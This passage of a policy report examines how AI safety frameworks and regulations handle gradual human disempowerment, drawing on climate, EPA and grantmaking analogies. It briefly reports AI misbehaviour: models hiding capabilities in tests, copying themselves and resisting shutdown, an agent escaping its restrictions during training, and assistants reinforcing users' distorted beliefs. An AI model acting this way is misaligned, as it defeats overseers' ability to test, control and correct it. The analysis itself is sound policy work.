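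The Act doesn't make clear what companies have to do, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement in *AI Act Documents*.

The Code has two lists of risks. Every company that signs must assess the four on the shorter list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The longer list contains examples that companies must draw on when they look for other risks. It includes the concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes.

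For each risk it identifies, a company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Samwald and colleagues allow qualitative estimates, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Someone who studies gradual disempowerment could supply such an estimate. The introduction to the Code also endorses precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, and it asks companies to consider how quickly people are adopting AI.

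Suppose a company is about to sell a model that lets firms replace most of their managers, as in Critch's story. When the company lists possible risks, it has to consider structural ones such as the concentration of power. It then decides which risks stem from its own model. The Act covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but people might lose influence because thousands of firms adopt models from several companies, including older models. If the company concludes that the risk doesn't stem from its model, it has no further duty to analyse it.

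The entry for loss of control would not cover the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, every model might follow its instructions.

If the company keeps the risk on its list, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does so by defining tiers, which must be measurable, based on what a model can do. For a risk outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code is therefore more flexible about gradual disempowerment than about biological weapons, but the company chooses the criteria and may choose lenient ones.

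Assessing one model at a time can also miss harm that many models cause together. Suppose ten companies supply equal amounts of AI, which together will reduce workers' share of national income by 20 percentage points. If one company withdraws its model, customers will switch to the other nine, and the share will still fall by almost 20 points. Each company could truthfully report that its own model makes hardly any difference. A regulator who read all ten reports would find no sign of the decline, and adding a probability to each report wouldn't reveal it.

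The Code treats some structural conditions as sources of other risks. These conditions include conflict or collusion between AI systems, how many people and businesses use a model, how closely people oversee it, and how vulnerable society is. A company that took these conditions seriously might, for example, foresee a sudden clash between trading systems, but it would have less reason to ask whether a government would neglect citizens who no longer paid taxes.

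Critics of an early draft also objected to its focus on individual models. In comments titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that the listed categories could take resources from systemic risks "more grounded in recent evidence", or lead companies to handle those risks without considering how people use AI. If Hugging Face was right that the neglected risks had better evidence, more evidence would not necessarily get a risk onto the list.

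### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies also write their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for a "tracked" risk, meaning one that OpenAI tests for and prepares safeguards against. OpenAI does not apply these criteria to gradual disempowerment, so the assessment in the right-hand column below is this report's own.

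| Criterion | Would gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Kulveit and colleagues describe one, but Davidson disputes it |
| Measurable: tests of a model's abilities closely track the potential for harm | Probably not, since the harm depends on how institutions use many models |
| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Unclear, since people might lose their influence but stay healthy and fairly rich |
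| Net new: it could not happen in this form without frontier AI | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to put it right | Only if people could not recover their influence |

None of the five criteria is a probability. Gradual disempowerment has the most difficulty meeting the criteria on measurement and the definition of harm. It could also fail the last criterion, because a slow process qualifies only if it cannot be remedied, and Thorstad would demand the most evidence for that part of the argument.

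A risk that fails a criterion can still receive attention. OpenAI has "research categories" for dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that might undermine its other safeguards. They include a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests, to copy itself and resist being shut down, and to help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI is working on tests for these dangers and may start tracking them later. A risk that cannot yet be measured may therefore be researched further instead of excluded, but every category concerns a model's abilities or behaviour.

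#### The removal and return of persuasion

Of the risks OpenAI's framework has tracked, persuasion is the closest to the cultural part of gradual disempowerment. The first version set its highest threshold for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead address it through measures such as rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

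In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and finds it unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from dealing with it too.

OpenAI then returned to manipulation because of regulation. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the four risks on the Code's shorter list, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks and estimates their probability and severity. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there exploratory, and is still developing a way to assess the risk. It thinks monitoring models for manipulation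 after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

This history shows that regulators can get a company to address a risk it finds hard to measure, though they can't make it easy to measure. It also suggests how they could get companies to address structural risk. If the EU moved concentration of power from the longer list to the shorter one, companies would have to assess it whether or not they had a good test.

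The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also less suited to slow harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". A cyberattack on a hospital network could qualify. If 10,000 firms each replaced 100 workers over ten years, a million people would lose their jobs without any single incident. The definition allows for other severe harms, but the four categories that OpenAI currently covers do not include gradual job loss.

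#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first policy also linked safeguards to levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

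The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, risk reports that outsiders can review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Competition is central to Critch's account of how people lose control, but in these policies it mainly affects how much a company will promise to do about other dangers. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations come closer to addressing competition directly, because a rule that binds every company removes some of the pressure on each.

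Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar pattern. The third version, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and research on AI itself, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Its manipulation level concerns a model that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, which could include a campaign to swing an election. This level would be much harder to apply to a culture that changed over decades because people enjoyed what AI produced.

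The three companies' frameworks are therefore poor evidence that a missing probability causes neglect. Takeover has a probability estimate, Carlsmith's 5%, but the companies cover the risk by testing for autonomy and deception, and the estimate has no visible role in setting their thresholds. To cover gradual disempowerment, they would need a comparable test, perhaps based on one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Even then, a company that can test its own model would struggle to measure the economy around it.

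### Human autonomy in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, is less restrictive because it is meant to inform governments. It imposes no duties and doesn't recommend particular policies. Its main categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last category covers effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

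The discussion of autonomy concentrates on individuals, and covers whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking critically, accept its mistakes too readily, or become dependent on AI companions. One study it describes followed doctors who had used AI for several months to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in about 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they started using it. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop.

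Such evidence is relevant to one step of the argument for gradual disempowerment, that people who can no longer do a task well are less able to supervise the AI that does it. But a doctor may lose a skill and still keep her vote, her income and her influence over the hospital. A report can contain good chapters on jobs and on individual autonomy without examining how the loss of one might speed up the loss of the other.

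The report's earlier edition, from January 2025, came closer when it discussed "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and gradually stop overseeing them. Both editions discuss loss of control at length even though they acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, so the lack of an agreed probability evidently did not disqualify it.

### Acting without a probability

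Companies have made expensive decisions in 2026 without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. "Critical" is the top threshold in OpenAI's framework, and the company treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. After further tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

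*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI accepted a burden like this as a precaution against a possibility, but the possibility concerned a threshold it had already defined. Nobody can apply "we cannot rule it out" to gradual disempowerment until someone defines "it", because without a definition the rule would either never apply or apply to every model.

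#### What the calls to pace development argued

Calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI are a harder case for anyone who thinks policy needs numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He also wrote that AI systems were starting to help build better AI systems across the industry. This claim is about something already happening, and people can check it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

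On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Their main reason, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, was that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They thought the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

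This reason is closer to Kulveit's position than to Carlsmith's, because it doesn't depend on misaligned AI. It also has no probability attached. The heads of a leading AI company proposed a limit on their own product because of a qualitative argument about human control.

Altman and Brockman's argument also concerns competition. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. If every company has to take the same precautions, none falls behind by being careful. Altman and Brockman still think that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

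The proposed limit would address the fear that people cannot understand AI, but it might do little about gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit's account, people lose influence once AI can do their work more cheaply, and this doesn't require AI vastly more intelligent than people. If governments allowed AI systems to be up to twice as capable as the best human experts, on some agreed scale, companies could still replace nearly all their staff with systems that stayed within the limit.

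#### From a reason to a rule

When OpenAI turned its argument into a proposed rule, it suggested using a numerical measure, perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options.

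OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recognizes two weaknesses in this measure, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Scores are hard to compare between companies, and they miss improvements that come from reasoning in steps. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores that OpenAI published, which came from its internal code.

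A better measure would have the same limitation for structural risk. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but structural risk also depends on how people use the model. Officials in one country might use it to check their work, while another country might use the same model to replace its officials. The call to pace development began with the aim of keeping people in control of their future, which the proposed threshold would not measure.

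It is also unclear how much the argument itself persuaded these companies to act. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch linked OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any incident. A manager who has seen an agent escape its restrictions does not need a forecast to know that it can happen. Incidents therefore help make a risk legible, but gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

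OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. A company can pause its own training for any reason it finds convincing, but a government that imposed a limit would be using a kind of coercion that Narayanan and Kapoor say must be justified in terms citizens could reasonably accept. In 2026, influential people called for restraint, and sometimes practised it, without a probability estimate, but it isn't yet clear whether legislators will turn such calls into binding law.

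### The sea-level range that left out rapid ice flow

People have had longer to see the consequences of omissions in older debates in science and regulation. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in how ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists had recently seen in satellite data that some glaciers were speeding up, but they had no models that could predict how this would continue.

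| IPCC report | Period of the projection | Range across all scenarios | Range for the highest emissions | Treatment of ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2090–2099 | 0.18–0.59 m | 0.26–0.59 m | Left out rapid changes |
| 2013 | 2081–2100 | 0.26–0.82 m | 0.45–0.82 m | Included them, except for a possible collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet |
| 2021 | 2100 | 0.28–1.01 m | 0.63–1.01 m | Included them, with a warning that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out |

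The rows are not exactly comparable, because the reports used different emissions scenarios, starting dates and definitions of a likely range. But the IPCC said it had more confidence in the 2013 projections partly because they included changes in ice flow, and the top of the range rose by more than 20 centimetres.

The 2007 report acknowledged the omission, stating that scientists understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper limit for the rise. It also roughly calculated that if ice flow increased in proportion to temperature, the upper end of the range would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres. Adding 0.2 to the original upper end of 0.59 gives 0.79 metres, close to the 0.82 metres at the top of the range six years later. The IPCC kept the rough figure out of its main table, but it turned out to be a better guide to later opinion than the figure that left the process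 out.

People who looked only at the table could also wrongly conclude that the danger had shrunk, because the top of the IPCC's 2001 range was higher, at 0.88 metres. A foundation could make the same mistake with AI if it added up only the risks that have estimates and called the result the total. A footnote might accurately explain what was missing, but fewer people would remember it than the total.

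Nobody yet knows how high the sea will be in 2100, so the case shows how scientists changed their minds but not who was right. Older projections can be checked against more years of measurements, and in 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues did this for an IPCC projection from the mid-1990s. The IPCC had expected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but other errors partly offset this. Leaving out a process may have little effect on a projection's accuracy for decades and still have a large effect later.

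The AI case differs in two ways. Scientists knew that ice flowing faster into the sea would raise its level and disputed only the amount, but some economists do not accept that automation would make people lose their influence at all. Also, melting ice adds to the rise from warming water, whereas gradual disempowerment and takeover are partly alternatives. If a misaligned system took power in 2035, people could not lose their influence gradually in the 2040s. An estimate of total risk that leaves out gradual disempowerment is therefore probably too low, but by less than the separate probability of gradual disempowerment.

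### Benefits that regulators cannot price

US government agencies have dealt with missing numbers for decades. Since 1981, presidents have required them to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Costs are often easy to express in dollars, because equipment such as a factory filter has a market price. Benefits such as healthier wildlife or less disease may be much harder to price. Official guidance tells agencies to describe the effects they cannot quantify and consider how important they are. It also allows agencies to calculate how large the unquantified benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

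The law professor Amy Sinden examined 13 years of cost-benefit analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*. In 80% of them, the EPA left categories of benefits out of its totals because it lacked data, even though it had described those benefits as important, significant or substantial, or potentially so. Sinden didn't measure how often the EPA overlooked those benefits when it made its decisions.

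When the EPA adopted a rule on mercury from power stations in 2011, it could put a price on only one small part of the benefit from reducing mercury, the higher intelligence of children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught themselves. That part was worth $4–6 million a year, while the rule would cost about $9.6 billion a year. The EPA justified the rule partly by the mercury benefits it could not price and partly by $37–90 billion of other benefits, mostly from removing fine particles with the same equipment.

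In 2020, under a different president, the EPA gave little weight to the reduction in particles and compared the billions in costs with the $4–6 million in benefits. It acknowledged the unpriced benefits but decided that they were not enough to meet the legal test that the regulation be "appropriate and necessary". In 2023, under another president, it reversed this conclusion and again gave the unpriced benefits considerable weight. The emission limits stayed in force throughout. Because these benefits had no dollar value, it was easier for each administration to reach the conclusion it preferred.

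The small figure was also misleading. Amanda Giang and Noelle Selin estimated in 2016 that the rule would bring Americans about $147 billion in lifetime benefits from lower mercury exposure up to 2050. Their estimate is very uncertain and covers several decades instead of one year, so it can't be compared directly with $4–6 million. But it suggests that most of the benefit was in the part the EPA had been unable to price.

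Agencies sometimes adopt a rule because of benefits they have not quantified. In 2014, US regulators required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the costs exceeded the benefits they had given a dollar value. They pointed out that many victims of reversing accidents were small children and that the driver was often a parent. No one had calculated the value of sparing a parent from killing their own child. But Congress had already ordered the regulators to improve drivers' rear visibility, so they were not entirely free to conclude that the benefits were too small.

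These cases support a limited version of the claim about legibility bias. An unquantified benefit can win when legislators or officials already care about it, but the outcome depends more on who is in charge. If that applies to AI, a foundation might fund work on gradual disempowerment under one director and drop it under the next, without any new evidence. The cases offer less guidance on whether the risk is real, because scientists already knew from poisonings that mercury damages the brain and were unsure only how much good a particular reduction would do.

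### Counting false alarms

The cases so far concern numbers that were too low because something was missing. People who take unquantified risks seriously can also make the opposite mistake and regulate something harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied this mistake in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report that builds on a 2007 paper they wrote with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms in environmental and health regulation, and concluded that only four really were false alarms.

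One of the four was the US response to swine flu in 1976. After a soldier died, the government began a programme to vaccinate the whole population and reached more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. The other two were a fungal disease of maize and the supposed danger to consumers from irradiated food.

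Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 cases into several groups. In some, they judged the risk to be real. In others, scientists had not settled the question, or the authorities had never regulated the supposed danger, so there was no regulatory mistake to count. Sometimes critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the problem was that avoiding one danger had increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is not a good reason to reject precaution.

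The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr. criticized the method in 2007. He thought checking the record was an excellent idea, but objected to how the researchers decided that a risk was "real". In his view, they had sometimes treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts, or a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such standards, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

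The count is sensitive to this kind of judgement. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 5%, but if a stricter reviewer counted a quarter of the other 84 as false alarms, there would be 25, or 28%. An unsettled case also isn't evidence for either side, since it may turn out to be a false alarm when the research is finished.

Even an undisputed count would not show how often precaution goes wrong. The researchers started with cases that critics had complained about rather than a sample of all regulations adopted on incomplete evidence. Critics may have picked the worst examples, which would make the 5% too high, or overlooked many harmless substances that people quietly stopped using, which would make it too low. The sea-level and mercury cases have a similar problem, since people study them partly because something important was missing. None of these cases shows how likely an unquantified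 risk from AI is to be serious.

Past false alarms are more useful for judging how much harm a mistake would do. The swine flu programme did harm because the government gave a vaccine to tens of millions of people before it knew whether an epidemic was coming. A foundation that pays three economists to study gradual disempowerment, and learns that there is little to worry about, has lost what it spent on their salaries. A government that banned companies from automating office work could lose a great deal more. Someone who worries about false alarms therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose the ban than the grant, even though both respond to the same unquantified risk.

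## Ways to rank a risk that has no agreed probability

A foundation that can afford to lose three economists' salaries still has to decide whether to hire them to study gradual disempowerment or to fund another study of AI takeover. It can choose without an agreed probability of gradual disempowerment, but it will need some other judgement to base the choice on.

### Break-even analysis

Suppose a foundation is choosing between two grants of the same size. A grant for work on AI takeover would remove one hundredth of a 5% risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. A grant for work on gradual disempowerment would remove three hundredths of the disempowerment risk, because few people have studied it and useful projects are still cheap. Nobody agrees on the size of this second risk, so call it *p*. The two grants lower the chance of catastrophe equally when 3% of *p*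 is 0.05 percentage points, which happens when *p* is about 1.7%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, this is the break-even probability, and the foundation should choose the disempowerment grant whenever it thinks *p* is higher.

A believer who puts the risk at 10% thinks the disempowerment grant would achieve six times as much as the takeover grant. A sceptic who puts it at 0.5% thinks it would achieve less than a third as much. If they accept the other figures, their dispute is about whether the risk is above or below 1.7%. The sceptic would have to more than triple his estimate to change his mind, and the believer would have to cut hers by more than four fifths. The believer has no reason to argue about this grant with someone who says 3%, because both their estimates are above 1.7%.

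The break-even point also depends on the probability assigned to takeover. If the sceptic doubts all stories of AI catastrophe and puts takeover at only 1%, the break-even probability falls to 0.33%. Then he too should choose the disempowerment grant.

US regulators call this method threshold analysis. Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, recommends it when benefits that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) required the office to revoke a 2023 revision of the circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which contains this advice. Sinden quotes a warning that cost-benefit analysis can mislead when important effects have no monetary value. A threshold at least shows how much those effects would have to be worth.

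The EPA's mercury rule cost $9.6 billion a year, or about $31 for each American. Leaving aside the benefits of reducing fine particles, the rule's unpriced benefits would have had to be worth nearly that much for it to break even. People can argue more easily about whether $31 is plausible than about an unknown total.

The weak point is the effect of the grant. The break-even probability changes a great deal with the share of the risk that the disempowerment grant removes:

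| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

If the grant removed only 0.3% of the risk, even the believer should prefer the takeover grant. Nobody has measured these shares, so a foundation that uses the method may end up arguing about whether research would reduce the risk instead of how large the risk is. That can still be an improvement, because a grantmaker can examine a project's plan and staff. But an applicant who promises to remove 3% of a civilization-wide danger should have to explain how the project would do it.

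### Ranges of probability

The foundation might decide that 0.5% and 20% are both defensible estimates of the probability of gradual disempowerment, and that it has no good reason to favour any figure in between. It can then use the whole range as its estimate. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. Across 100,000 possible futures, the disempowerment grant would prevent between 15 and 600 catastrophes, while the takeover grant would prevent 50.

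A cautious foundation ranks one grant above the other only if that grant is better at every probability in the range. The disempowerment grant would be better throughout a range of 2% to 20%, and the takeover grant would be better throughout a range of 0.1% to 1%. The range of 0.5% to 20% includes the break-even point, so the foundation does not rank either grant above the other.

An open ranking differs from a tie because it can stay open even when one option improves slightly. If the takeover grant prevented 55 catastrophes instead of 50, that would break a tie, but the ranking here would remain open because 55 is still between 15 and 600. The foundation can then choose for other reasons, such as which applicant is more capable or which project would teach it more.

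A foundation that wants an answer from the figures themselves needs a decision rule. The table shows the results of applying four such rules to the same range, in catastrophes per 100,000 futures. For simplicity, the two risks are assumed to add up.

| Rule | Takeover grant | Disempowerment grant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint: catastrophes prevented if the probability is 10.25% | 50 | 308 | Disempowerment |
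| Worst case for the grant: fewest catastrophes it could prevent | 50 | 15 | Takeover |
| Worst case for the world: catastrophes remaining if the probability is 20% | 24,950 | 24,400 | Disempowerment |
| Minimax regret: most that a wrong choice could cost | 550 | 35 | Disempowerment |

"Prepare for the worst" can therefore support either grant, depending on what the funder fears. A funder worried about wasting money chooses the takeover grant, because they focus on the case where the disempowerment grant does the least good. But in the most dangerous world, gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance, so a funder who fears catastrophe chooses the disempowerment grant.

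Minimax regret compares how far each choice could fall short of the best one. If the true probability is 0.5%, a foundation that chose the disempowerment grant prevents 15 catastrophes instead of 50, a regret of 35. If the true probability is 20%, a foundation that chose the takeover grant prevents 50 instead of 600, a regret of 550. The rule is to choose the grant with the smaller maximum regret, which here is the disempowerment grant.

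The midpoint and minimax regret always favor the same grant when there are only two grants and the benefit rises in proportion to a single unknown probability, as in this case. A foundation therefore shouldn't count their agreement as two separate pieces of support.

Both rules also depend heavily on the top of the range. If the foundation lowers the top from 20% to 2%, the midpoint falls to 1.25%, where the disempowerment grant prevents only about 38 catastrophes. Both rules then favour the takeover grant. They switch back to the disempowerment grant when the top rises above about 2.8%, so the decision may rest on the highest figure that somebody was willing to defend, and an applicant has a reason to defend a high one.

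### Dividing the money between views

A foundation can also fund several views at once. The best-known model is the policy that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls worldview diversification. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, set out the reasons for it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving. He considered putting probabilities on all of these beliefs, but thought most of the figures would be poorly grounded and did not know how much weight to give the result.

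Karnofsky's argument applies only if the funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and extra money spent on any one of them achieves less and less. He guessed that, for some causes, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose this is true of ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending ten times that sum on the best one does 10 units of good, while dividing it equally among all ten does 5 + 9, or 14.

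The argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. Karnofsky also did not think the argument applied to an individual giving even $100,000 a year, because that person would not run into diminishing returns.

He added an argument from fairness. Before they knew who would be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on what the others cared about. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to share the winnings. Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, planned to treat each part of its money as if it belonged to a different person.

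Diminishing returns could justify some spending on gradual disempowerment even if AI takeover looked much more important. Suppose a funder has $100 million, nobody else funds work on either risk, and returns fall smoothly at Karnofsky's rate. Moving the last $10 million from takeover to gradual disempowerment would give up only about 6% of the good done by the first $10 million spent on takeover, so the move would be worthwhile if it did more good than that. It could do so even if gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as the main alternatives, as Davidson guesses, provided that the first $10 million spent on either risk would reduce it by the same proportion.

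#### Who gets a share?

Worldview diversification would not automatically protect research on gradual disempowerment. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four current worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Gradual disempowerment and takeover would most naturally both fall under global catastrophic risk. In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its capital to "buckets" concerned with the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity. The money in each bucket would then go wherever it best served that bucket's goals. Within the bucket, an applicant with no probability estimate would again compete with one who could cite Carlsmith's 5%. To prevent this, the foundation would have to divide the bucket again, between different views of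 how catastrophe happens.

An obvious objection is that the shares are arbitrary. Coefficient Giving says it divides money largely according to how credible it finds each worldview, and that it has no precise formula. In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered asking its staff to enter their own figures, discussing the disagreements and taking medians, while leaving the final decision to the funders. This would make the judgements visible but would not show that they were right. The foundation would no longer need a probability for gradual disempowerment, but it would have to say how credible the argument was, and people might disagree about that just as much.

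An equal split also depends on how the funder counts the views. If a foundation divides $10 million equally between takeover and gradual disempowerment, each gets $5 million. If it counts economic, cultural and political disempowerment as three views, those three get $7.5 million in total. Dividing the money by credibility avoids this only if the three views' shares add up to the share that gradual disempowerment had as a single view.

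A deeper difficulty is that views about value may have no common unit. The 2018 update gives the example of someone who is unsure whether a chicken's life matters 1% as much as a human's or not at all. If they average the two views in units of human lives, chickens count for a good deal. If they use chicken lives instead, a human life is worth either 100 chicken lives or an astronomical number, and the average makes humans overwhelmingly important.

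The same thing can happen with disempowerment. Suppose a funder thinks a comfortable but powerless future is equally likely to be as bad as extinction or only a hundredth as bad. Measured in extinctions, its average badness is about 0.5, and the break-even probability rises from 1.7% to 3.3%. Measured in disempowerments, extinction is either equally bad or 100 times as bad, which averages to 50.5, and the break-even probability is 84%. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the funder should not rank the risk on either figure alone.

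Open Philanthropy also found a principle about "outlier opportunities" appealing. Under this principle, the foundation should make a grant that would do an unusual amount of good according to one plausible view if doing so gives up only an ordinary amount of good according to another. For example, a leading economist who has always dismissed gradual disempowerment might offer to spend a year testing the argument for it. A funder who mainly worries about takeover could support her without deciding how to divide the rest of the budget.

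### Early signs and conditional forecasts

A foundation can also pay to find out more before it commits. It chooses something observable within a few years, decides beforehand what each result would mean for the larger danger, and adjusts its grants accordingly.

The largest study of this kind so far is *Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic published in January 2026 with two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead to actions that didn't reflect their values. One Claude model removed conversations where these risks were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

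Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In typical severe cases, an assistant confirmed someone's belief in a conspiracy against them, or wrote every message they sent to a romantic partner.

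These rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. When they compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for nearly two thirds of a rate of 1 in 1,300.

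The study also covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs. They think the true figure is probably higher, since many people would never come back and tell Claude.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025, but the cause is unclear. One possibility is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 480 are complaints about simple mistakes. If the complaints fall by half, the worrying share rises from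 2% to 2.6% even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

Users' ratings of conversations may be more relevant to structural risk than the rates are. People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but less often when they appeared to regret acting on the assistant's advice. A company that trained its assistant to win immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make it worse for people, much as Christiano feared with measurable goals. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's own systems for scoring answers in training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much.

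#### When an indicator becomes a streetlight

If a government stopped listening to its citizens, their conversations with Claude might still look healthy. *Who's in Charge?* describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what the paper measures. It also counts losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values, so someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost power.

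Other published figures measure the danger less directly. Anthropic also reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding assistant, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This suggests that some people are delegating more, but a programmer who leaves an assistant alone for 45 minutes can still reject its work. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, such as AI's share of the economy, are more directly relevant to the argument but harder to measure.

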